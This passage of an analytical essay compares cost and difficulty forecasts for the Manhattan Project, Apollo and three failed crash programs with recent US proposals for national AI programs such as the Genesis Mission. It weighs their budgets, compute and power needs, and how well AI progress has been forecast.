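| September 1942 | General Leslie Groves, from memory | Under $100 million | The whole project |
| December 1942 | Bush, in a report that went to President Roosevelt | About $400 million | The whole program, including operation |
| End of the war | Actual spending | $2.2 billion | Plants, towns and research |

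The first and last figures come from the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), and the second and third come from Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. Groves, who took charge in September 1942, recalled the fourth in his memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending* (2025). He may have been remembering one year's budget, since the government had set aside roughly $85 million for 1943.

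The project cost from four to more than 400 times its estimate, depending on which estimate is used. The larger multiples mean very little, because Bush's $4–5 million was never meant to pay for a factory and Compton's committee left out most of the work. The fairest comparison is with the sum Roosevelt approved for full-scale construction in December 1942. The Department of Energy gives that sum as $500 million, but Bush's own *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), in the National Security Archive, gives $400 million, of which $85 million was already in hand. The project therefore cost about 4.4 or 5.5 times the approved sum, or slightly less in real terms, since prices rose by about a tenth over the next three years.

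That overrun is worse than the average for any type of project in Flyvbjerg's data. Individual plants did badly too. Bush's report estimated that the gaseous diffusion plant, which was to enrich uranium by forcing it through a porous barrier, would cost $150 million. It cost $500 million, even though Groves had cut back what it was supposed to do. The electromagnetic plant began as a small $10 million installation and had almost 22,000 workers by the spring of 1945.

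But Bush warned when he gave the $400 million figure that nobody could estimate the amount "even approximately because of the many completely unknown factors". He explained that the figure had risen since June because the physicists now thought a bomb would need 25 kilograms of material instead of 5 to 10, and because he still had three production methods after hoping to narrow four down to one or two.

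His forecast of the date was much better. He gave an extremely small chance that bomb production would begin before June 1944, a somewhat better chance for the end of that year, and a good chance for the first half of 1945. The first test took place on 16 July 1945. Groves treated time as more valuable than money, so the errors showed up mainly in the cost.

So Roosevelt and his advisers underestimated the cost, but unlike Hirschman's planners, they knew they didn't know what it would be. They didn't have a low opinion of their own inventiveness either. Bush thought Germany might be a year ahead, and expected American "energy and resourcefulness" to close the gap if the race lasted long enough. He concluded that any technical obstacle facing both sides was welcome, because it would make the race longer.

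### The optimistic report from London

The best case for the Hiding Hand comes earlier, in the summer of 1941. Bush had asked the National Academy of Sciences whether uranium research could matter in the coming war. Its first committee thought a bomb was possible eventually, but not before 1945. A second committee, which looked at the engineering, could not promise any immediate applications, and both reports disappointed Bush.

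Then a draft report arrived from the MAUD Committee, a British group that had studied whether a bomb was possible. The committee estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. It recommended gaseous diffusion and dismissed the other methods, including plutonium production. According to the Department of Energy's history, this report was a turning point for the American effort.

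The report was too optimistic. The bomb took four years and needed more material than predicted, and the diffusion barrier caused so much trouble that the British had abandoned diffusion by 1944. The more cautious American forecast of "not before 1945" was correct, but it had not prompted anyone to act.

Two things count against reading this as an example of Hirschman's story, though it looks a lot like one. First, the British report was also right about something important that the first American committee had missed, which is that a sufficiently pure mass of uranium-235 could explode using fast neutrons. This gave Bush true information that he needed, that the bomb was physically possible. Second, Roosevelt didn't rely on the British figures alone. Compton's committee checked them and came back in November with a less optimistic range of 2 to 100 kilograms. By the time Roosevelt answered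 in January 1942, the country was at war. British optimism may well have saved several months, but it is harder to believe that the United States would have refused the project altogether without it.

### The plutonium crisis of 1944

The Manhattan Project's leaders planned a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb, both of which would work like a gun, firing one piece of material into another. Plutonium is made in a reactor, and Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who had identified it, warned that plutonium left there would pick up an unwanted isotope, which could make the weapon go off too early and fizzle. In 1944, researchers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, tested the first reactor-made samples and found he was right. On 17 July the project's leaders gave up the plutonium gun.

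This came at a bad time. The government was spending $100 million a month, and the first of the large reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, was nearly finished. Its plutonium would be useless in the war unless Los Alamos could make a different bomb design, implosion, work. Implosion had been a low priority for most of 1943 and still looked unlikely to work in the summer of 1944. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reorganised Los Alamos that same month, creating one division to design the implosion bomb and another to develop its explosives, and a year later the laboratory had a working bomb.

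The plutonium problem fits Hirschman's mechanism better than any other episode in the project. It emerged late, when people had committed too much to give up, and they solved it with an approach they had earlier neglected. But Seaborg had foreseen the difficulty, and a few people had been working on implosion since 1943, so Oppenheimer could expand an existing effort. The uranium bomb also didn't depend on solving the plutonium problem, and in August 1944 Groves promised one by 1 August 1945 regardless.

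If the Manhattan Project's leaders had known about plutonium-240 in 1942, they would probably have started serious work on implosion sooner, or perhaps put more money into uranium. Neither choice would have ended the project. Their ignorance delayed the plutonium bomb, and it is hard to find any way that it helped.

Two months later, a second surprise turned out well for the opposite reason. The first Hanford reactor started up, ran for a few hours, and then slowly lost power because a by-product of the reaction was absorbing the neutrons that kept it going. DuPont, the chemical company that built the reactor, had added many extra fuel tubes, although some of the scientists complained that it was being too cautious. By loading those tubes, the operators could raise the power enough to overcome the problem. DuPont's engineers had assumed that something would go wrong and left room for it,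 though they hadn't predicted this particular fault.

The uranium plants needed more improvisation. Groves had skipped the pilot stage to save time, and as a result the electromagnetic plant had leaking tanks, failed welds and magnets that shorted out. He had to shut down its first unit in December 1943. The following spring, Oppenheimer told him that the Navy was developing another separation method, thermal diffusion, which Bush's advisers had passed over. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to bring a large thermal diffusion plant into operation. Under this pressure, his staff found a creative solution that nobody had planned. They ran three imperfect processes in sequence, using slightly enriched uranium from one as the raw material for another.

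### Would they have refused?

Knowing the true cost probably wouldn't have stopped the Manhattan Project. Conant thought the crucial question was whether atomic bombs would decide the war or merely add to other weapons. If they would decide it, Smyth reports, there was "virtually no limit" to what the country should spend. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the project cost $20 billion in 1996 prices up to August 1945, or about 0.6 percent of the roughly $3.3 trillion spent on the whole American war effort.

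Groves similarly recalled that $100 million was much less than the Army's construction program, which he helped run, spent in a normal week. At that rate, the final cost of $2.2 billion equaled less than 22 weeks of Army construction spending.

A longer schedule might have stopped the bomb project. Bush warned that without top priority for materials, delays could make it inadvisable to continue the project for use in the war. Roosevelt might have decided differently in 1942 if he had known that Germany would surrender before any bomb was ready, and that the Germans were nowhere near building one. But those were facts about the war and the enemy, not about how hard a bomb was to make. Knowing more about that difficulty would, if anything, have made him less worried about a German bomb.

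The leaders also kept open the option of stopping. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who managed the project day to day, says in Manhattan Project Voices' *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview Part 3* that they normally held enough money to cover their commitments and the cost of shutting down, and never worried about having the full sum to finish. Willie Brown advised the opposite, digging a hole too big to abandon.

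Nichols recalls in an interview transcript at the Nuclear Museum that, until 1945, only three members of the House and three of the Senate knew what they were funding. The Department of Energy's history calls secrecy a blessing in disguise because it let Groves ignore ordinary politics. Most legislators therefore did not know the cost, and perhaps some would have objected if they had. But the people in charge were keeping a military secret from Congress, and they knew about the difficulties when they made their own decision.

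### Apollo's price, refused and then accepted

Apollo, the program that landed Americans on the Moon in 1969, started with an accurate estimate of its cost. On 20 December 1960, President Eisenhower's science adviser told the cabinet that a landing would cost between $26 billion and $38 billion. Robert Seamans, then NASA's third-ranking official, attended the meeting and describes it in NASA's *Project Apollo*. The cabinet sighed, someone joked that the scientists would want to go to the planets next, and Eisenhower asked what the best space program for $1 billion would be.

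Seven weeks later, a NASA group under the engineer George Low produced a far lower estimate. The group allowed $3 billion for the spacecraft and $4 billion for the rockets, and concluded that a safe landing needed no inventions or breakthroughs. Seamans calls the estimate low. It left out Gemini, the program in which astronauts practised meeting and docking in orbit, and allowed much too little for facilities and operations.

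Apollo is not a textbook case for Hirschman, because President Kennedy had heard a much higher estimate than Low's $7 billion before he approved it. *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities* reports that James Webb, whom Kennedy had just appointed to run NASA, gave him a figure of more than $20 billion on 14 April 1961, two days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in orbit. Kennedy thought this was too expensive and put off deciding. Six weeks later he asked Congress for the landing anyway, and told it that no space project of the period would be "so difficult or expensive to accomplish".

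The web page *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program* retells a well-known story, from Piers Bizony's biography of Webb, about how Webb arrived at his number. His staff first gave him $10 billion. He told them they were assuming that everything would work every time, and they came back with $13 billion. He then told Congress that Apollo would cost more than $20 billion, and explained to his colleagues that he had put an "administrator's discount" on their figure.

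The story may have been embellished. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* treats $20 billion as NASA's initial estimate and doesn't suggest that Webb padded it. But the broad point doesn't depend on the anecdote, because Low's group estimated $7 billion in February and Webb told the president more than $20 billion in April.

*Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (Dreier, 2019) uses NASA's budget requests to estimate Apollo's final cost at $25.8 billion. NASA had reported $25.4 billion to Congress in 1973. The often-quoted figure of about $20 billion leaves out buildings, salaries and the tracking network. Adding Gemini and the robotic lunar probes would raise Dreier's total to $28 billion.

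| Estimate | Cost ratio if Apollo cost $25.8 billion |
|---|---|
| Low's group, $7 billion | 3.7 |
| Webb's staff in Bizony's story, $13 billion | 2.0 |
| Webb, $20 billion | 1.3 |
| Eisenhower's adviser, $26–38 billion | 0.7–1.0 |

These ratios ignore inflation. Adjusting for it would lower Webb's to about 1.2. The same program could look very badly or very well managed, depending on whose forecast was recorded.

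Kennedy wasn't completely open with the public about the cost. In his speech he mentioned $7–9 billion in additional money over five years, a period that would end before the landing. But Aviation Week's *From The Archives* shows that in June 1961 the trade press, citing Webb, was already reporting a price of $25–30 billion for five years of the space program. By 1963, estimates for Apollo ran from $20 billion to $40 billion, and Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before* reports that NASA's budget request met significant resistance in Congress for the first time, but the program survived.

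A candid estimate helped to stop Apollo under Eisenhower, which slightly supports Hirschman, but it did not stop the program under Kennedy, which is strong evidence against the idea that such programs need concealment. Kennedy went ahead five months later because he put a higher value on reaching the Moon. Gagarin's flight and the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had embarrassed the United States, and a Moon landing looked like a race it could win.

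Webb had practical reasons to give a high number. He worried that the sense of crisis would pass and that politicians would drop the economic part of their promise. If he asked for $20 billion at the start, he wouldn't need to come back for another $13 billion when enthusiasm had faded.

Many of Apollo's difficulties were still hidden in 1961. NASA hadn't yet decided how to land, and it never built the giant Nova rocket that several of its plans included. The best new idea came from John Houbolt and others at NASA's Langley laboratory, who argued for leaving the main craft in orbit around the Moon and sending down a small lander. They finished their report in October 1961, long before NASA was "caught" in Hirschman's sense. The worst shock came in January 1967, when a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts. NASA redesigned the capsule, but it is grotesque to suppose that the program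 gained from failing to foresee the fire.

### Three programs without a rescue

Kennedy cancelled another crash program, to build a nuclear-powered aircraft, in the same spring that he decided to send astronauts to the Moon. The Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission had been working since 1946 on the aircraft, which could stay up for days without refuelling. The obvious problem was that a reactor needs a lot of heavy shielding to protect the crew, and an aircraft can't carry much weight.

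The planners of the American nuclear-powered aircraft were open about its difficulty and cost. In 1948 a study group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology judged that nuclear flight was probably feasible but would take about fifteen years and at least $1 billion. The government spent about $1 billion. It funded two competing reactor designs, ran jet engines on reactor heat in ground tests, and flew a working reactor in a converted bomber that still used its ordinary engines. No aircraft ever flew on nuclear power. In March 1961 Kennedy told Congress that a militarily useful one was still a very remote prospect, and by then long-range missiles had taken over much of its intended job.

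This program had one of the most accurate cost forecasts of its time, measured by cost ratio. Its engineers were committed, stubborn and often ingenious, and they had fifteen years to be creative. They made real progress on reactors, but they couldn't make the shielding light enough for a useful aircraft.

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build computers that could draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge and communicate with people in ordinary language. The planners chose logic programming, in which a computer answers questions by deducing consequences from stated facts and rules. They set a target of 100 million to a billion such deductions per second, perhaps a thousand or more times what ordinary machines could then do.

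The ministry spent a little over 50 billion yen, around $400 million. Its researchers built several parallel computers and the software to run them, and trained a generation of Japanese computer scientists. But they did not produce the reasoning machine, and few companies wanted what they had made. They had not foreseen that ordinary chips would improve so fast that special-purpose machines would lose most of their advantage, or that writing down what people know would be far harder than processing it quickly. When the main project ended in 1992, the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

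The United States answered in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, planned to spend about $600 million over five years but spent about $1 billion over ten. It promised a vehicle that could drive itself across country, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. DARPA also set dates for advances in computer vision, speech and reasoning that nobody yet knew how to make, so its plan was much like the pseudo-comprehensive programs that Hirschman described.

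The vehicle could eventually follow a road at modest speeds, but it had trouble with shadows and changing light, and DARPA dropped the project before it could do what the plan had promised. The initiative as a whole did better, helping to pay for a generation of parallel computers and for university research on self-driving vehicles that others continued for decades. DARPA's work on planning also led to a scheduling program that the military used to move forces for the Gulf War. Officials later said that this program alone had repaid all the agency's past spending on AI.

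If that were true of the initiative, it would be a striking example of a benevolent hiding hand, but the scheduling program was only partly the initiative's work, and the officials had an obvious interest in making the claim. It is safer to conclude that Strategic Computing missed its stated goals but produced some useful results. The Fifth Generation project also missed its goals and produced fewer useful results. Neither program failed by running far over budget, so their failures would hardly show up in a study of overruns alone.

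### What the five cases can tell us

Looking only at the bomb and the Moon landing selects cases by their outcome, since both projects succeeded. Someone was too optimistic at the start of all five programs. The British thought a bomb would take two years, Low thought the Moon would cost $7 billion, and the planners of the AI programs thought they could schedule discoveries. Since both the successes and the failures began with optimism, it can't explain why some succeeded.

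Underestimating the difficulty might still have been necessary to get these projects started. Among these cases, only Eisenhower refused a project after an honest forecast, and his refusal lasted only until his successor wanted a Moon landing more than he had. These five cases also don't show how often crash programs succeed, because they are ones people remember, for good or bad reasons.

The successes had other advantages that could explain the difference just as well.

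| Program | Pressure to finish | Technical routes | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | World war | Several at full scale | $2.2 billion, mostly in under three years |
| Apollo | Public deadline and Soviet rivalry | Several studied, one chosen | $25.8 billion |
| Nuclear aircraft | Cold War, no firm date | Two reactor designs | About $1 billion over 15 years |
| Fifth Generation | Commercial rivalry, ten-year plan | One main approach | About $400 million |
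| Strategic Computing | Rivalry with Japan, dated milestones | Several technologies | About $1 billion over ten years |

Urgency helped mainly by making the goal more valuable. Leaders therefore accepted costs that they would have refused in peacetime, and they could do so knowingly. Urgency also made some difficulties worse, as the broken magnets in the electromagnetic plant show.

The amount of money matters even more than the table suggests. At its rate in mid-1944, the Manhattan Project spent as much in ten months as the nuclear aircraft program did in fifteen years, before adjusting for inflation. A team with that much money can solve problems in many ways that don't depend on having underestimated them. But money can't solve every problem, and nobody can be sure that ten times the budget would have produced a good nuclear bomber, or a reasoning computer in 1992.

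Pursuing several methods at once is the advantage that fits the Hiding Hand worst, because it depended on planners doubting their own forecasts. In May 1942, Conant's committee recommended pursuing four methods because its members couldn't tell which would work. That autumn, some of them were tempted to put all the money into the electromagnetic method, but Conant talked them out of it.

Suppose, for example, that each route to a goal has a 40 percent chance of working, independently of the others. Adding a second route raises the chance of success from 40 to 64 percent, and a third raises it to 78. But planners who underestimate the difficulty, and think each route has a 90 percent chance, will expect the second to add only 9 points. They may well build only one to save money, which leaves them with a 40 percent chance. The routes to the bomb weren't fully independent, because all of them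 would have been useless if the weapon itself hadn't worked. Even so, when the plutonium gun failed in 1944, the project still had uranium because its leaders had refused two years earlier to assume that any one method would work.

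## Which account fits proposals for an AI crash program?

Several recent American plans for AI borrow the Manhattan Project's name. We don't know how they will turn out, so we can't yet count them as cases of a benevolent or malevolent Hiding Hand. But the proposals are public, so we can check what their sponsors said about cost and difficulty when they made them. The sponsors didn't use Hirschman's or Flyvbjerg's terms, so applying either account to their plans is an inference.

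### What the sponsors asked for

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, made the boldest proposal. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved, is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It wanted Congress to provide money and authority for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Defense Department to give the program's orders top priority with suppliers.

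The recommendation gives no cost, date or list of obstacles. It also defines AGI in two different ways, as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and as systems that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A machine that matched a competent person at everything would meet the first definition but might be years from meeting the second. The program's leaders could therefore disagree about whether they had built AGI, whereas the Manhattan Project's leaders had no such doubt about whether they had built a bomb.

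President Trump launched the Genesis Mission a year later. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order that created it, compares its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. It tells the Department of Energy to build a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI agents that could test hypotheses and run parts of experiments. The order sets many deadlines, from 60 days for a list of challenges to 270 days for a first demonstration on one of them, but no budget. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the larger goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Axios' *Trump orders wide-ranging "Genesis Mission" to boost AI research* (2025) reports that officials stressed the scale of the effort but gave no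 cost estimates.

The Super Intelligence Force, announced in October 2026, has the smallest job of these proposals despite its grand name. Trump had just ordered the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (The White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026), so the name doesn't mean that the group will build a superintelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes a task force that will coordinate federal work to keep America in the lead and will consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others. It reports to the president and his chief of staff and has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

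| | Commission's AGI program | Genesis Mission | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 2024 | November 2025 | October 2026 |
| Goal | Reach AGI first | Double the productivity of American science and engineering | Coordinate federal work on AI leadership |
| Date | None | Within a decade | None |
| Budget at launch | None | None | None mentioned |
| Obstacles its sponsors named | None in the recommendation | A year later, money and unusable data | None in the announcement |

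Only the commission proposed anything like a crash program, and it did not set a near-term target date. Genesis spreads its money across hundreds of projects over ten years. The Force is a committee with no project of its own, so it has no project difficulties that anyone could hide.

### What a program that size would buy

The commission did not give a cost, so the most useful figures come from outsiders. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) started from the earlier programs' shares of the economy. Manhattan Project spending peaked at 0.4 percent of American output, which would now be about $122 billion a year. NASA spending reached 0.8 percent at the peak of Apollo, which would now be about $244 billion a year.

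Berg and Ho then estimated how much computing this would buy, using the standard measure of AI training, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Three years of spending at the Apollo rate would pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. They got a similar answer, about 3 × 10²⁹, by projecting how many AI chips American companies would own anyway and assuming that the government put most of them to work on one model. They concluded that a national project could manage about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, which is 10,000 times what it took to train GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the existing trend.

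These figures show how much computing the money would buy, but not what AGI would cost. Nobody knows how many operations AGI needs, or whether any number would be enough with present methods. A cost ratio requires an estimated cost. A program that kept buying computers until someone declared success would have no such estimate, so it could never have an overrun.

Berg and Ho assumed ample money and political support, and they admit to setting aside major difficulties, such as a war over Taiwan that cuts off the supply of chips. They also point out that developers have to do smaller trial runs, one after another, before they can run a model a thousand times larger than the last one, and that extra money doesn't shorten this work much.

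Genesis is far smaller. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, about 1 percent of the $122 billion in a Manhattan-sized year. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft in November 2026 set a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. Other federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, which is about 4 percent of $122 billion.

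### Would the true price stop it?

Unlike Hirschman's planners, the sponsors of these plans are confident in their own inventiveness. At the launch of Genesis, its director, Darío Gil, said it would solve "challenges once thought impossible". The people who would do the work, at national laboratories and AI companies, invent things for a living, and Hirschman thought such people least needed a Hiding Hand.

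Congress is a better candidate for the timid planner, since it has to pay. Gil told Wilkinson that Genesis is "limited by funding" and that persuading Congress is his highest priority. But legislators may refuse money because they prefer other research, even if they don't doubt anyone's inventiveness. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil has had to deny reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis.

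A Congress that refused $1.2 billion would probably refuse $122 billion. So the commission's program may well meet the condition that an honest estimate would have stopped the project, which is the hardest condition to establish for the World Bank dams.

Unlike a dam, which doesn't get built if a country turns it down, AGI development would continue at private companies if Congress turned down a national program. Berg and Ho project that spending on AI hardware in the United States will average about $230 billion a year even without a national project. The country would give up the two years that they think a project could save, and they attribute about one of those years merely to pooling computers that companies would have bought anyway.

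Three years of spending at the Manhattan or Apollo rate comes to between $366 billion and $732 billion. If that brought AGI two years sooner, each year gained would have to be worth at least roughly $183 billion to $366 billion, or 0.6 to 1.2 percent of American output, to justify the spending. If the extra computing had only a one-in-five chance of bringing AGI forward at all, each year would have to be worth roughly 3 to 6 percent.

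That is a lot of money, but not for a machine that outperforms the best human experts at every task. Advocates who think the commission's AGI can be built could publish the price and still have a strong case, if they also think AGI would do more good than harm. Rivalry with the Soviet Union persuaded Kennedy to pay for Apollo. The commission makes a similar appeal to rivalry with China, and USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's attempt to control every stage of AI production. Hiding the price would help only with legislators who, perhaps rightly, could not be persuaded that AGI is worth this much.

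The commission's multiyear contracts would commit the government before the worst problems appeared, as Hirschman's mechanism requires. They would also make a hopeless program harder to stop. By contrast, Congress is funding Genesis through a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026.

### What the Manhattan Project label hides

Comparing AI with the Manhattan Project suggests that the goal is certain to be reachable if a government spends enough and hurries. Comparisons with the Tennessee Valley Authority made dams look easy, but this one can't do the same for AI, because most people know that the bomb was hard to build and enormously expensive. The label is therefore an unusual kind of pseudo-imitation, which hides the chance of failure but not the cost.

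Planners could learn from the Manhattan Project, whose leaders funded several methods at once. A national AI project that pooled the country's chips for one giant training run would instead depend on a single design. If the companies stay separate, they can try different designs, and a failure at one doesn't set back the others. Berg and Ho looked only at how large a run the government could manage, and they say they aren't recommending it.

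Berg and Ho think an "AI Manhattan Project" usually means one that the government starts, that brings private companies' AI resources together, and that spends a share of national output similar to that of the bomb or the Moon landing. The commission's proposal has the first feature and might acquire the others. Genesis has the first, a little of the second and none of the third. The comparison has some basis because the Energy Department's laboratories grew out of the wartime project, as Trump's order states, but Genesis's funding is about a hundred times too small to match it.

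### Thirty-three challenges

Genesis looks more like Hirschman's other method, the pseudo-comprehensive program. Trump's order gave the energy secretary 60 days to identify at least 20 challenges, so the White House set a minimum number before anyone had identified the problems. The list has grown from an initial 26 challenges to 33, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), and the government has added aims for quantum computing.

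Hirschman thought such a list hides its authors' ignorance of the cure, and the headline goal raises that suspicion. Doubling scientific productivity in ten years would require growth of about 7 percent a year, but neither the order nor the department's launch statement explains how to measure it. If the goal isn't met, officials can point to whichever of the 33 challenges got too little money.

The comparison with Uruguay is limited. The 1951 report on Uruguay presented its items as parts of one cure, whereas Genesis is a collection of 297 research projects, most of which can succeed or fail alone. Some have targets that outsiders can easily check. For example, a team led by Brookhaven National Laboratory intends to simulate up to a billion situations on the electric grid in 24 hours. If it fails, a project on reactor design at another laboratory can still succeed.

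Many of the projects do share a need for data. The order allowed 120 days to identify the first datasets and draw up a plan for adding more. A year after the launch, Gil told Wilkinson that getting the government's data into a form AI can use still requires "a huge amount of effort". The order had listed digitising and standardising the data among the tasks, so the difficulty wasn't hidden, though its extent may have been underestimated.

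Genesis also follows Hirschman's advice to start small. The Energy Department offered $293 million in March 2026 for work on 21 challenges and is making the awards in two phases. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports $159 million for the second phase in October. If later money depends on earlier results, the first phase will work as a pilot, and nobody will need to underestimate the difficulty to get started.

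### Who gains if the answer is yes?

The AI proposals claim high benefits, as in the malevolent account, but they give no cost estimate rather than a low one. A missing estimate isn't an underestimate, and Flyvbjerg's database couldn't include it. But leaving out the costs can influence a decision in much the same way as understating them, because readers have nothing to subtract from the benefits. It also protects the sponsors, since nobody can later show that they exceeded their estimate.

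AI, cloud and data centre companies would get money from the contracts the commission recommended, though the commission would not. Unless the government paid by results, the companies would keep the money even if AGI never arrived. Reuters noted that one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the government. That is a reason for outsiders to check the forecast, but it isn't evidence that anyone slanted it, and nobody has produced evidence of strategic misrepresentation in any of the three plans.

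The $2.5 billion that companies have promised Genesis consists of computing time, access to models and the like, so they have less of the "skin in the game" that Flyvbjerg and Sunstein want than if they had promised cash. A company can value free use of its own model at the list price even though providing it costs much less, and the company may gain a customer. The department is also proud that its March offer attracted more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, but scientists would want grants whether or not Genesis could double their productivity.

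The administration isn't eager to act as an outside check on the industry either. The Force followed a voluntary accord under which AI companies would largely police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. As a partner, the administration can still audit the companies' forecasts, but it has less reason to publish a bad result.

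### Chips waiting for electricity

The best evidence about hidden difficulties in an AI program really as large as the Manhattan Project comes from data centres. Berg and Ho calculate that the giant training run they consider would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants of over 3 gigawatts have typically taken about five years to build, but Berg and Ho still thought a government could find the electricity by the end of 2027, because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity that year. They estimated the plants would cost about $8 billion.

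The buildings themselves have a mixed record. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre in just over four months, when 16 months would normally have been impressive. It got round a shortage of grid power by bringing in portable gas turbines. This resembles the improvisation Hirschman described, but neighbours in Memphis complained about the pollution. The Energy Department had its Lux supercomputer running in less than a year.

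Other projects have fallen behind schedule. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, cut its revenue forecast in November 2025 because a developer was running late on a data centre. A month later, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had pushed back some of the data centres it was building for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labour and materials. Oracle denied that any site needed for its contracts was late. These are single cases, and there is no sample of AI data centres comparable to Flyvbjerg's 2,062 projects.

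Delay would probably do more damage than cost overruns. Power plants in Flyvbjerg's data cost 36 percent more than estimated on average. The same overrun on $8 billion of gas plants would be about $3 billion, or less than 3 percent of one year's spending at the Manhattan rate. But Berg and Ho assume that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing every year. If the government bought $100 billion of chips and they sat for a year without power, it would waste about $23 billion even with no cost overrun, because the same computing would cost about $77 billion by the end of that year.

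The government would also be competing with everybody else for turbines. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading AI company will be using about 10 gigawatts by December 2027. The top priority with suppliers that the commission wanted would let a federal program buy first, but it wouldn't increase the supply. Some of the program's computing would therefore leave less for companies working towards the same goal.

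### Has everyone underestimated AI?

The best argument for applying Hirschman to AI is that people have underestimated how inventive it would be. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI's scores on several tests a year ahead. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* that the forecasters expected the best model to score about 13 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, and it scored 50. But progress was slower than they had predicted on a test of whether image classifiers could resist deliberately altered pictures.

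The surprises in mathematics have become much larger. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, which settled the Navier–Stokes problem. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), which also describes a dispute over credit for the method. Two months later the company released AI solutions to the two big open problems in optimization, as Sophie Huiberts calls them in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026).

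Results like these changed the mind of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had been one of the better-known sceptics about fast progress. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

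If Patel is right, anyone who judged an AI program by the forecasts of early 2026 would have rated its benefits too low. This fits only half of Hirschman's account, because the people who underrated AI weren't the ones proposing the programs, and no hidden difficulty forced anyone to make the discoveries. The companies made them by doing what they already planned to do. The discoveries are a reason to raise the benefit forecast openly, and a planner who did that would not need a low cost estimate.

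The planners of the Fifth Generation project and the Strategic Computing Initiative made the opposite error. So while railway planners can apply a fixed correction to their forecasts, the record of AI forecasting doesn't support one in either direction.

Well-informed people still disagree widely about how fast AI will advance. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would improve itself explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. His median date for the automation of all work was 2040. A three-year program might finish just in time if Patel's forecast is right, but if Erdil's is right, it would probably end more than a decade early and leave many obsolete chips.

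There is also a gap between what AI can do and what people get out of it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads didn't rise to match. Someone who had expected releases to grow as fast as coding would have forecast 2.8 times as many releases and got 1.3 times as many, a benefit ratio of about 0.46. Among the project types in Flyvbjerg's data, only bus rapid transit has a worse average.

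*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The developers doubled the number of changes they proposed, and their colleagues later undid no larger a share of them than before, so the extra code wasn't necessarily bad. But people still have to decide what is worth making, review it and persuade someone to use it, and those steps can take as long as before.

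Genesis could meet the same problem. A computer can check a mathematical proof in minutes, which is partly why AI has advanced so fast in mathematics, but an alloy for a reactor has to be tested in one for years. If thinking takes half of a research project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes 55 percent as long as before, so its productivity rises by about 80 percent, short of doubling. Robotic laboratories, which the order also asks for, might shorten the other half. It would be more useful to ask the sponsors how much time these laboratories can save than whether AI is creative.

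### When the danger is that it works

Some critics would oppose an AGI crash program even if it finished on time and within budget. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would not stand by while the United States built a machine that could dominate it. China might sabotage the project, and a rapidly growing desert data centre would be hard to hide. On their view, the Manhattan Project comparison fails on secrecy, which mattered most in 1942, because the bomb's leaders could hide their work from the enemy for most of the war, or believed they could.

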